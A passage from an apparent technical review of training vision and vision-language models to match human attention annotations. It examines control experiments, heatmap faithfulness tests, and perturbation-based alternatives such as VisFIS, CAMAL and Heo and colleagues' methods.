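A few recent studies include a similar control, and their results differ from those on VQA-CP. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B with one reward for correct answers and another for attending to the objects the model mentioned in its own reasoning. A separate model located those objects. As a control, the paper rewarded attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre of every image.

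Averaged over 25 benchmarks, the model scored 63.5 without an attention reward, 63.4 with the central rectangle and 64.3 with boxes based on its reasoning. So in this case, adding an attention target alone didn't help, and the choice of region mattered. But the boxes that raised the score weren't human ones, and the paper's reimplementation of an earlier method that uses human boxes scored 63.6, almost the same as no attention reward.

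It's also unclear how much the successful version changed what the model looked at. After training, the model's responses were about a third shorter and referred to larger regions. When Berger and colleagues gave the same text to the models from before and after training, the two attention heads measured by the reward put no more attention on the relevant regions in the trained model, although attention to those regions rose slightly across the whole layer. Most of the improvement in the reward seems to have come from the model writing about regions it already attended to.

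Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, used a stricter control for human maps. Knights tuned one copy of a vision transformer to match records of where people looked in 10,000 photographs, and a second copy to match the same maps shuffled so that each photograph was paired with a different photograph's map. Shuffled maps still reflect general habits, such as looking near the centre, but random scores would not.

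The correct maps produced better agreement with people on all five measures. They also gave the model a small preference for attending to small objects, as people do, whereas the original model preferred large objects and the model with shuffled maps had no clear preference. But accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, corrupted and shifted images. The training also penalised changes to the model's final representation of each image, which limited how much its answers could change. The human marks clearly determined what the attention map looked like, but there is no sign in this experiment that they improved what the model used to reach its answers.

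*From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes a weaker control, which compares masks that a network learns to generate for the task with a target based only on each pixel's brightness. The learned masks worked better. This suggests that the content of the target matters, although brightness isn't random and could be an unusually bad guide.

Studies still don't routinely include a control with the annotations in the wrong place. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Evidence*, report average gains of 2.5 to 3.1 points from training attention on boxes around the evidence. Their summary of the ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a method) covers the shape of the target, the mix of examples and which responses the loss applies to, but not misplaced boxes. When Berger and colleagues reimplemented the method with their own model and data, it scored 62.9, below the 63.5 they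 got without an attention reward. In medical imaging, Hossain and colleagues vary the heatmap method, the segmentation model and the weight of the loss, but these tests don't show whether the masks have to be in the right place either.

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the effect of annotation can be confused with that of another change. Kittisut and colleagues recorded eight radiologists and trainees reading 80 chest X-rays, blacked out the areas each reader hadn't looked at, and trained networks on the results. Combining the gaze of three or more readers raised F1 by 5.3 to 7.5 points. But the networks trained with gaze first updated all their layers on the blacked-out X-rays, while the comparison networks trained only their final layers. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of gaze from that of the extra training. They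 could have done so by also training networks on X-rays with the same amount blacked out in the wrong places.

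## Plausible heatmaps and faithful heatmaps

Training with human marks moved HINT's gradient scores at least slightly towards the marked regions. This matters only if premise 1 is true and gradient scores show what the model uses.

### Keeping and removing regions

Faithfulness tests hide part of the input and record how the model's confidence changes. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, used two of them. The keep test hides everything except the regions that the heatmap ranks highest, and the remove test hides only those regions. (Papers usually call the results sufficiency and comprehensiveness.) If p is the probability that the model gives to its answer on the full picture, then:

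keep score = p − (probability with only the top regions visible)

remove score = p − (probability with the top regions hidden)

A faithful heatmap should have a low keep score and a high remove score. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to some bananas being green. The probability falls to 0.85 when only the bananas are visible and to 0.3 when they are hidden. A heatmap that ranks the bananas first has a keep score of 0.05 and a remove score of 0.6. Ying and colleagues averaged each score over the top 10%, 25% and 50% of regions.

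Catching the common errors takes both tests. If the picture has two bunches of green bananas and the heatmap highlights only one, the keep score is close to 0, which looks good. But the remove score is also close to 0, which is a bad result, because the other bunch is still visible. If the answer instead depends on two objects, such as a ball and the cube beside it, and the heatmap highlights only the ball, the remove score looks good because hiding the ball ruins the answer. The keep score then exposes the error, because the ball alone isn't enough to produce the answer.

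### What hiding does to the input

A network needs a complete input, so the software has to replace the hidden regions with something. In these models, each region is a list of numbers from an object detector. Ying and colleagues tried replacing the numbers with zeros, −1s or another region's numbers, and also tried shuffling them or adding noise. They chose −1s, which gave the best average accuracy when used in training. But a list of −1s is unlikely to resemble the numbers for any real object.

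The model's confidence may therefore fall because the input is strange rather than because the evidence is missing. Results on CLEVR-XAI suggest the effect is large. CLEVR-XAI is a set of computer-generated pictures of simple solid objects, with questions and exact masks of the relevant objects. With ordinary training, the keep score was 34.7 percentage points and the remove score was 47.6. Ying and colleagues also trained a version on pictures with randomly chosen regions hidden. Its keep score was −5.3 and its remove score was 22.5. The negative keep score means the model became slightly more confident with most of the picture hidden.

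Random hiding contains no information about which regions matter. It may have spread the model's reliance over more regions, but much of the original drop in both tests probably occurred because the inputs were unfamiliar. A high remove score can therefore come from a fragile model as well as from an accurate heatmap.

For this reason, Ying and colleagues used models trained with random hiding when they compared different kinds of heatmap. These are some of their results on CLEVR-XAI:

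| Heatmap | Keep score (lower is better) | Remove score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-one-in | −5.2 | 22.4 |
| Leave-one-out | −5.0 | 14.3 |
| Attention weights | 1.2 | 20.5 |
| Gradients for the correct answer | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| SHAP | 17.1 | 2.9 |

Keep-one-in scores a region by hiding all the others, while leave-one-out hides only that region. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates each region's contribution from many combinations of visible and hidden regions. Keep-one-in has an advantage in the tests because it hides regions the same way they do.

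Attention weights did better than gradients on both tests, and the average scores on GQA and VQA-HAT also favor attention weights. Selvaraju and colleagues, however, chose gradients for HINT because they had found them much more faithful than attention weights. The two comparisons used different data and hid different numbers of regions, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show that it isn't safe to assume gradients are faithful in general.

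Oddly, gradients were still the best choice for training. Ying and colleagues' method, VisFIS, reached 72.6% validation accuracy with gradients and 71.9% with keep-one-in. The gap is small, but it doesn't suggest that a more faithful heatmap makes a better training target.

### VisFIS

Ying and colleagues wanted a method that, unlike HINT, would lose its gains if the human marks were random. Their method, VisFIS, adds four terms to the usual answer loss, similar to the four methods that Dembinsky and colleagues compared. The sufficiency term trains the model to answer from the marked regions alone, and the uncertainty term trains it to be unsure without them. These two terms change the input, so they could change what the model uses even if its heatmaps were completely unfaithful. Only the other two terms, invariance and alignment, train a heatmap. Invariance scales the heatmap to a fixed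 length and penalises any score, positive or negative, on an unmarked region. Alignment rewards cosine similarity between the heatmap and the human scores.

The experiments used CLEVR-XAI, a sample of about 101,000 training questions from GQA, and VQA-HAT. For VQA-HAT, the main results cover only "other" questions, which avoids the yes/no questions that inflated earlier results. As in VQA-CP, the answer frequencies in the shifted tests differ from those in training. The table shows percent accuracy for the Bottom-Up Top-Down model:

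| Training | CLEVR-XAI, ordinary | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.37 | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random hiding | 71.72 | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT | 71.32 | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| Self-Critical Reasoning | 71.48 | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS | 72.82 | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random regions | 69.70 | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

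On shifted CLEVR-XAI data, VisFIS gained 7.0 points with the correct regions and lost 3.5 with random ones. So the gain depended on which regions were marked, unlike HINT's gains on VQA-CP. The size of the gain is less certain, because VisFIS gained only 2.4 to 3.4 points on the shifted tests when Ying and colleagues divided the CLEVR-XAI questions at random in three other ways. For LXMERT, the transformer model, the gain was 1.1 points.

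The random control is also harsher for VisFIS than it was for HINT. With random regions, the sufficiency term often hides the objects the question is about but still trains the model to answer. This could easily harm the model, so a drop below the baseline doesn't show how much the heatmap terms depend on correct marks.

A more detailed control gave random regions to one term at a time and correct regions to the other three. Accuracy on the shifted test was 43.8% with correct regions for all four terms. It fell to 36.7% when sufficiency had random regions, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty, but rose slightly, to 44.2%, for invariance. So the invariance term, which is closest to the original right-reasons penalty, apparently didn't need the human marks at all. Correct marks mattered most for the sufficiency term, which doesn't use a heatmap.

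The results for the alignment loss are better evidence for heatmap training. In this control, the loss helped only when the marks were correct, and when Ying and colleagues added it alone to the answer loss, accuracy on the shifted test rose by 4.8 points.

### When plausibility goes with correct answers

Across the models trained on CLEVR-XAI, the average plausibility of a model's heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.14 with its accuracy, with a margin of error of 0.19. This gives little support to the usual explanation for such gains, which is that the model's heatmaps become more like the human ones.

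Ying and colleagues found a clearer pattern in about four million individual test predictions, which they sorted into three groups by how faithful the heatmap was. For the keep test, a heatmap was in the best group if its top regions preserved the model's confidence to within one percentage point, and in the worst group if confidence dropped by at least 25 points.

Among the most faithful heatmaps, plausibility was strongly related to accuracy. About 90% of predictions were correct when the heatmap closely matched the human marks, compared with about 12.5% when the match was very poor. Among the least faithful heatmaps, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy.

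If the question is about a cube and a faithful heatmap highlights an irrelevant ball, the model probably used the wrong object and had little chance of answering correctly. An unfaithful heatmap is weak evidence of which object the model used, whether or not it matches the human mark.

Model confidence could explain part of this. A prediction with probability 0.2 can't lose 0.4 when the software hides part of the input, so the group with the best remove scores contains only fairly confident predictions. But a good keep score doesn't require a confident prediction, and the pattern was similar for both tests. It also held for the other two datasets and for LXMERT, though less strongly in some cases.

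Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't show that making a faithful heatmap more plausible causes the model to answer correctly. Easy questions might produce both good heatmaps and correct answers. The relationship may also be weaker on photographs, where a shortcut often leads to the correct answer. For example, if a classifier recognises boats by the water, its faithful heatmap would look implausible, but it would still be right about most boats.

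VisFIS, the most accurate model in these tests, had less plausible heatmaps than the baseline. Its plausibility score (a rank correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100) was 22.67, compared with 28.82 for the baseline. Someone who chose the model with the more plausible heatmaps would have picked the baseline, which was 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

Part of the explanation may be that an implausible heatmap can misrepresent the model. In models with low average plausibility, 51% of the least plausible heatmaps were also in the least faithful group, compared with 2% in models with middling plausibility. So the implausible heatmaps of a low-plausibility model often aren't evidence that it used the wrong objects.

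Training on human marks also didn't generally make the heatmaps more faithful. Models that did better on the keep test tended to do worse on the remove test. The exception was a model trained with the sufficiency and uncertainty objectives, neither of which trains a heatmap.

### Metrics for the "right reasons"

A model's behaviour may show whether it uses the right evidence, even if its heatmaps can't. Ying and colleagues tested three behavioural measures on ordinary CLEVR-XAI questions: accuracy with only the marked regions visible, confidence with only unmarked regions visible, and how often the answer stays the same when unmarked regions are added.

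VisFIS improved all three. For example, accuracy with only the marked regions visible rose from 48.8% to 76.7%. But random hiding, which used no human marks, raised it to 73.6%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the model adapting to inputs with hidden regions, without learning which regions are relevant.

These measures also didn't help to predict accuracy on shifted data. Across the models, ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with shifted accuracy, while predictions that also used the three measures had a correlation of 0.852. Accuracy with only the marked regions visible had a correlation of 0.333 on its own, and the other two measures did worse. Ying and colleagues still consider these properties desirable but don't recommend using them to predict performance on shifted data.

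### Does training one kind of heatmap improve another?

VisFIS's plausibility score may also be low because the maps measured were not the ones it trained. VisFIS trained gradients for the correct answer, but Ying and colleagues calculated plausibility from keep-one-in maps for the predicted answer. The trained maps may have become more plausible even if the measured maps did not.

Training one kind of heatmap can make another kind more plausible. When Ying and colleagues used alignment alone, they applied it to averaged gradients, and the plausibility of the keep-one-in maps rose from 28.8 to 37.2. If both kinds of map reflect what the model relies on, a real change in what it relies on should appear in both. If only the trained map improved, that would suggest that training had mainly changed the map.

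In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tested this on Decoy MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with a grey square as a shortcut. They trained small convolutional networks with penalties on different heatmaps, then measured the percentage of the square that each heatmap highlighted. They also trained a network without a heatmap loss, adding corrected example images to its training data instead.

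| Measure | Ordinary training | Penalty on input gradients | Penalty on Grad-CAM | Corrected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 14.7 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Test accuracy | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 98.9 |

Penalising input gradients removed the square entirely from two of the heatmaps. Grad-CAM still highlighted about an eighth of the square. LIME, which covers different parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output, still highlighted about a third.

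The penalised network scored 98.8%, the same as a network trained on digits without the misleading squares, so it can't have been relying on the squares much. What remains in the Grad-CAM and LIME maps is therefore more likely to be mostly error in the maps. Friedrich and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the network "still relies on wrong reasons when generating explanations".

Results from the network trained on corrected images support this reading. That network also stopped being fooled, and its Grad-CAM and LIME scores were close to those of the network with penalised input gradients. But its input gradients still highlighted 7.3% of the square, compared with 0.0% when training penalised them directly. Training a heatmap directly may therefore make it look cleaner than the change in what the network relies on would alone.

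In the same experiments, a version of HINT that trained Grad-CAM heatmaps to highlight the digit raised accuracy to 96.6%, but the heatmaps also highlighted more of the square than before (46.8% compared with 38.7%). Combining the penalties on input gradients and Grad-CAM lowered the Grad-CAM score for the square to 3.1%, but gave slightly worse accuracy than penalising input gradients alone.

Scores for different heatmaps of the same network can even move in opposite directions. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), one penalty on skin-lesion images cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 5.4%, while the LIME score rose from 63.6% to 67.4%. Accuracy hardly changed, but the study had no shortcut-free version of these images for comparison, so accuracy can't show which heatmap was closer to the truth.

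### Supervising mean activations

*Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (September 2026) shows a weaker link between two kinds of map. It trains networks to recognise defective glass bottles. Its map is the unweighted average of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, scaled to between 0 and 1. The loss compares this map with a mask of the defect and, on bottles without defects, penalises activation anywhere.

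Training the average of the feature maps avoids second-order gradients, but the average doesn't depend on how later layers use the maps. Take two feature maps, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. Their average is [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. If the later layers ignore the first map, its Grad-CAM weight is 0, so the top-left cell is 0 in the Grad-CAM heatmap. That cell still has the highest value in the average. Training the average can therefore move activity onto a defect without making the classifier use that activity.

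The results fit this. The study measures how well each map separates defective pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For EfficientNetB0, trained with extra synthetic images, the average map improved from 0.531 to 0.627. Grad-CAM rose from 0.752 to 0.772, which could be chance. For MobileNetV2, Grad-CAM also stayed about the same.

ResNet-50 was the only network with a statistically significant improvement in Grad-CAM score, from 0.543 to 0.579 with real images and from 0.485 to 0.537 with synthetic ones added. It was also the worst classifier in the study. The loss had no effect on ConvNeXt-T, the fourth convolutional network. Its Grad-CAM score on real images was 0.877 with or without the loss, the best of the four.

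Classification didn't change significantly for any of the networks. Each training run tested the maps on only 9 to 12 real defective images, so the study could easily have missed small effects. Still, its conclusion that masks improve "where defect classifiers attend" is too strong. For most of the networks, the masks improved only the kind of map that the loss trained, or nothing at all.

### CAMAL

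CAMAL, the method that Hundal and colleagues published in May 2026, trains Grad-CAM directly and includes a test of faithfulness. The loss is the average heatmap value outside the object minus the average value inside it:

heatmap loss = β − α

Here α is the average heatmap value inside the mask and β is the average outside. For the heatmap [[1, 0], [0, 1]] with only the top-left cell marked, α is 1 and β is 1/3, so the loss is −0.67. The best possible value is −1, which requires the heatmap to fill the whole mask. Hundal and colleagues want the heatmap to cover the whole object, and they use outlines instead of boxes, so filling the mask adds little background. But if a classifier needs only a cat's face, a heatmap that covers the whole cat may be more plausible and less faithful.

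Their other contribution makes training cheaper. Computing Grad-CAM separately for a batch of 32 images takes 32 extra backward passes through the network. CAMAL adds up the 32 class scores, one per image, and makes a single backward pass from the total. For two images with scores y₁ and y₂ and feature maps A₁ and A₂:

∂(y₁ + y₂)/∂A₁ = ∂y₁/∂A₁ + ∂y₂/∂A₁ = ∂y₁/∂A₁

The second image's score doesn't depend on the first image's feature map, so ∂y₂/∂A₁ is zero and one pass gives the same gradients as separate passes. This assumes that the network processes each image independently. Batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNet and EfficientNet, breaks that assumption during training because it uses averages over the whole batch. Unless the software holds those averages fixed, the gradients can mix information from different images. Even with the single pass, training took up to 73% longer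 than ordinary training, depending on the network and dataset.

Hundal and colleagues tested six networks on breast ultrasound images, pets and flowers. For ResNet-18 on the pet images, the overlap (IoU) between heatmap and object rose from 10.8% with ordinary training to 67.2% with heatmap training. For a vision transformer on the flowers, it rose from 5.6% to 80.8%.

To measure faithfulness, they set pixels to zero in order of heatmap value, highest first, and recorded the model's confidence as pixels were removed. They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a blank image and restoring the highest-valued pixels first. They summarised each test by the area under its confidence curve. For a faithful heatmap, this area should be small for removal, because confidence should fall early, and large for insertion, because it should rise early.

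Compared with ordinary training, CAMAL lowered the area for removal by 13.6% and raised the area for insertion by 6.4%. The improvement of over 35% given in the abstract is relative to a method that takes its target regions from CLIP, a model that links images and text. Ordinary training is the more useful comparison for deciding whether to use a heatmap loss at all, and relative to it, plausibility rose several times over but faithfulness rose only modestly.

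Even the modest gain is hard to interpret, because CAMAL changes both the network and the heatmap that determines which pixels to remove. Confidence might fall faster because the heatmap is more accurate, because the network relies more on the object, or because the network is less robust to missing pixels. Removing pixels in the same order for both networks, such as object first and background second, would show more directly whether reliance had changed. Setting pixels to zero also makes images unnatural. If the heatmap fits the object closely, removing the object can leave a silhouette that still reveals its shape.

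CAMAL was more accurate than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. But the CLIP-guided method was as accurate as CAMAL overall, even though its heatmaps overlapped the objects by only 2 to 13%. So CAMAL's improvement in accuracy probably didn't come from the close match between its heatmaps and the objects.

### Testing explanations on models with a known shortcut

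Hiding regions is an indirect test because nobody knows what the model uses. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, June 2026) tried to avoid this problem by training two models with different, known strategies. Both models answer questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?"

The grounded model's training pictures also contain red squares that aren't left of the circle, so it has to use the circle's position. In the other model's training pictures, every red square is left of the circle, so that model can get every answer right by counting red squares and ignoring the circle.

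Belsare and colleagues checked that the second model had learned this shortcut. Its accuracy was 100% on its own kind of picture and 49% on the grounded model's pictures. On sparse grids, it correctly answered only 8% of counting questions with two reference shapes, but 100% of questions that didn't involve position. According to the main text, the two models had the same loss functions. But the appendix describes adjusting the loss that trains the model to locate objects, so the pictures may not have been the only difference between them.

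A faithful explanation should show that the grounded model uses the blue circle and the shortcut model doesn't. Belsare and colleagues measured how much of each heatmap fell on the objects needed for the correct answer, including the circle. For a gradient-based version of MultiViz, the share was about 0.44 for both models. For MultiSHAP, a relative of SHAP, it was 0.616 for the grounded model and 0.689 for the shortcut model. The MultiViz scores therefore didn't distinguish the two models, and the MultiSHAP scores made the shortcut model look better grounded.

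The comparison isn't quite fair to MultiSHAP. The detailed results score each model on its own kind of picture. The shortcut model's pictures have no misplaced red squares, so a method that highlights every red square would score higher on them whichever model it was explaining.

Belsare and colleagues also count it as an error if a heatmap highlights a misplaced red square, arguing that changing such a square can't affect the correct answer. But moving it to the left of the circle would change the answer, and the grounded model may have to check each red square's position to decide whether to count it. A faithful heatmap could therefore highlight some of the misplaced squares.

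A fairer test would run both models on the same pictures and compare how strongly their heatmaps highlight the blue circle. Moving the circle should often change the grounded model's answer but not the shortcut model's, so a faithful heatmap should highlight the circle only for the grounded model.

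## A clean heatmap does not prove independence from the background

A gradient can be almost zero for a shortcut that decides the answer. Suppose x₂ is 1 if a photograph contains water and 0 if it doesn't, and a model's output includes the term σ(20(x₂ − 0.5)). Here σ is the sigmoid function from GAIN's soft mask, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The factor of 20 makes its rise from 0 to 1 steep:

| x₂ | Value of the term | Gradient |
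|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |

Every photograph has an x₂ of 0 or 1, so the gradient is about 0.0009 for all of them. Yet switching x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the output by almost 1. An input-gradient heatmap would be nearly blank over the water. This correctly shows that a tiny change in x₂ has little effect, but removing the water changes x₂ by 1.

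A penalty on the squared gradient, as in the right-reasons loss, would be about 0.0000008 here and would add less than 0.001 to the total loss even with a λ of 1,000. Scaling the heatmap first, as VisFIS's invariance objective does, helps only if the gradients for the bird are just as small.

Training could lower the heatmap loss by making the model depend more on the water, which is a counterexample to premise 2. If the factor is 5 instead of 20, the gradient at both values of x₂ is 0.35, and switching x₂ changes the output by 0.85. Raising the factor to 20 makes the gradient almost 400 times smaller but the change in output larger.

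Premise 3 also needs care. New photographs have an x₂ of 0 or 1 too, so the gradient would stay low and their heatmaps would look just as clean, even though the model has depended on the water all along.

Integrated gradients would detect this shortcut in photographs with water, because adding up the slopes from 0 to 1 gives 0.9999. In a photograph without water, the path starts and ends at x₂ = 0, so the total is 0 even though adding water would change the answer. Real networks have no single water variable. The example shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

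### Water in the cells over the bird

Grad-CAM can also fail because a cell in a late layer can carry information about its surroundings. Suppose a 2×2 map has a bird in the top-left cell and water in the bottom-right. One filter in the last convolutional layer responds to a bird with water around it. Its feature map is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] for a bird on a lake and all zeros for the same bird in a forest.

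If the "waterbird" score is 4 times the sum of this map, every cell has a gradient of 4 and the heatmap is [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. If the mask marks the bird, all four losses that Rao and colleagues compared reach their best values. But replacing the lake with trees lowers the score from 4 to 0. HiResCAM gives the same heatmap because it corrects how Grad-CAM weights the cells but doesn't change what they contain.

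A cell can draw on its surroundings only within its receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it. Stacking layers enlarges this region. One 3×3 filter covers a square 3 pixels wide, and two in a row cover a square 5 pixels wide, or 7 if the first filter moves two pixels at a time.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated receptive field widths for common networks. Each cell of the final feature map has a receptive field 212 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 483 pixels wide in ResNet-50. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so in ResNet-50 even a corner cell can depend on the whole picture.

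Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on a network they built to be blind to a strip at the bottom of the image. They disconnected the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last convolutional layer, or 64% of the map. But this hid only the bottom 24% of the image from the classifier, because this overlap meant the upper rows still carried information from further down.

A cell can have access to the whole picture, but it doesn't use all of it equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence of pixels in a cell's receptive field follows a bell curve, and that the effective field covers only a fraction of the theoretical one. A cell over a waterbird therefore mostly describes the bird and whatever is near it, which is usually water.

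Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained networks to recognise 200 species of bird, then tested them on the same species pasted onto new backgrounds. One version blanked the background in the image. Another left the image alone and blanked the background cells in the last layer. If the cells over the bird described only the bird, the two versions should do about equally well. These are the percentages correct:

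| Network | No masking | Last layer masked | Image masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, frozen | 66.0 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| ViT-B, frozen | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer, in which each patch can use information from every other patch. "Frozen" means that only the final classification layer was trained. Masking the image did better in every row, usually by a lot. For the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B, masking one stage before the last gave 80.0%, so the benefit grew as the mask moved towards the input.

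The two ConvNeXt rows are the most relevant to heatmap training. With frozen features, masking the last layer gave most of the benefit of masking the image. After fine-tuning, it gave only 2.2 of the 10.8 points gained by masking the image. One explanation is that fine-tuning let the network move background information into the cells over the bird, which were the only ones the classifier could still use. The two training recipes differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. A loss on a late heatmap gives the network a similar opportunity to move background information.

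In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two-class Waterbirds task with perfect bird masks. Accuracy on the worst group was 97.2% when they masked the image and 84.0% when they masked late features. A ViT-B with no masks reached 95.8% in the same table, so pretraining and tuning can matter more than a late mask.

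The problem also occurs between parts of the same object. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026), Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict attributes of a bird's head from the features over its wing. With features from DINOv3, a recent pretrained transformer, the wing worked almost as well as the head. Birds with black heads may simply tend to have black wings, so they also extracted features from each part with the rest of the image hidden. Predicting one part's attributes from a different part then worked much less well, which suggests that the wing's features had contained information from the head.

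Training on late heatmaps can still work. Li and colleagues' classifier learned to recognise boats without water, and Rao and colleagues got better Waterbirds results with an ordinary ResNet-50 when they used heatmaps from the last layer rather than the input. But a network can lower the loss either by using the water less or by storing information about it elsewhere, and the heatmap alone can't show which happened.

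### Why gradient penalties need smooth models

Heatmaps computed at the input avoid the receptive-field problem but not the sigmoid problem. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) argues that this problem is general, because a gradient penalty constrains a model only near its training examples.

Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a small task of classifying points on a plane. The network should use the horizontal position and ignore the vertical one, so the boundary between the classes should be vertical. With the right-reasons penalty, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between, so moving a point straight up could still change its predicted class. The boundary straightened only when they also put a strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters, which makes its output smoother.

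Smoothness helps because it limits how quickly the slope can change. Suppose the slope is zero at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and its rate of change (the curvature) never exceeds c. The slope can then reach at most c/2, at the halfway point, so the output can change by at most c/4. To guarantee a change of no more than 0.1, c has to be 0.4 or less. The steep sigmoid's curvature reaches about 38.

Their first theorem makes a similar argument for regression with two features, where the second is the shortcut. It assumes that the model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The process has a length scale for each feature, roughly the distance over which the output can change much. Both length scales follow the same distribution, and the slope along the shortcut is exactly zero at every training point. If the shortcut then changes by δ, the theorem gives a lower bound on the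 change in output:

f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δ(a/b) × Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

Here a/b is the average of 1 divided by the squared length scale, and Θ means "of the order of". Even when the slope is zero at the training points, the remaining dependence shrinks only if a/b does, which requires long length scales and therefore very smooth functions. Both features share the distribution, so this also smooths the model's response to the feature it should use. A neural network has the same problem, because a general penalty on its parameters can't smooth only the shortcut.

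The theorem is better read as support for the intuition than as a precise prediction. The proof uses approximations, including one that assumes δ is much smaller than the distance to any training point. The Θ also hides constants whose signs depend on the data, and a lower bound with an unknown sign doesn't guarantee any change. The toy problem is more convincing. Heo and colleagues add a similar analysis for a small ReLU network, in which the possible change grows with the size of the parameters.

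### Training on changed backgrounds

Their alternative is to change the irrelevant region during training and require the same answer. This still uses the mask but no longer uses a heatmap:

total loss = loss on the image + λ × largest loss when each irrelevant pixel changes by up to κ

In the sigmoid example, κ has to be large enough for x₂ to cross the steep part of the curve. With κ = 0.3, an image with x₂ = 0 can only reach x₂ = 0.3, where the term is still about 0.02. With κ = 1, it can reach x₂ = 1, where the term is almost 1. The label stays the same, so the model can't get a low loss on both versions of the image while depending on x₂.

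The second theorem covers this kind of training, for the same Gaussian process:

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C(a/b) × δ_max × f_max

δ_max is the largest distance along the shortcut from any possible input to the nearest training point, and f_max is the largest output. C measures the gaps in training. An input counts as covered if the model's loss on it is below a small threshold, and C is the largest distance along the shortcut from any possible input to the nearest covered one. If training covers everything, C is 0 and the bound is 0 too, however short the length scales are.

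So this method can reduce dependence on the shortcut without smoothing the whole model. But the theorem doesn't show that training will make C small, only what follows if it does, so the comparison with the first theorem is a little uneven.

Finding the largest loss exactly is usually too hard, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- **Average.** Add random noise to the irrelevant pixels several times and average the losses.
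- **Worst case.** Search for the most harmful change with projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking networks. They used seven steps. The search can miss the worst change.
- **Interval bound.** Give each irrelevant pixel a range of values and calculate the range each later number could take. Training then uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others.

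The interval version never underestimates the worst case, but its ranges can become much too wide. Suppose x₂ lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes x₂ and another computes −x₂. Their sum is always 0, but adding the two ranges gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up over many layers, and Heo and colleagues recommend this version only for small networks. On the skin-lesion images, training with it took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as with the right-reasons penalty. The worst-case version took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training.

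### Many irrelevant pixels

Random changes work poorly when many irrelevant pixels carry the same clue. Heo and colleagues show this with linear regression. D irrelevant features each equal the correct answer exactly, while the one relevant feature equals it plus noise with variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best weights are then:

each irrelevant feature: 1/(D + K)

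the relevant feature: K/(D + K)

With K = 10, a single irrelevant feature gets 9% of the total weight. Ten together get half, and a thousand get 99%. The noise in a thousand copies mostly cancels out when the model averages them, so together they predict better than the relevant feature. A photograph's background can have thousands of pixels.

This proof covers only the average version with independent noise. Noise that changed all the irrelevant features together wouldn't cancel out. The worst-case version could in principle find such a change, but Heo and colleagues argue that its search also gets harder as the number of pixels grows.

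They therefore combined perturbations with the right-reasons penalty, which acts on the gradient of every irrelevant pixel directly. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Right-reasons penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Average | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst case | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
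| Interval bound | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Worst case + penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bound + penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

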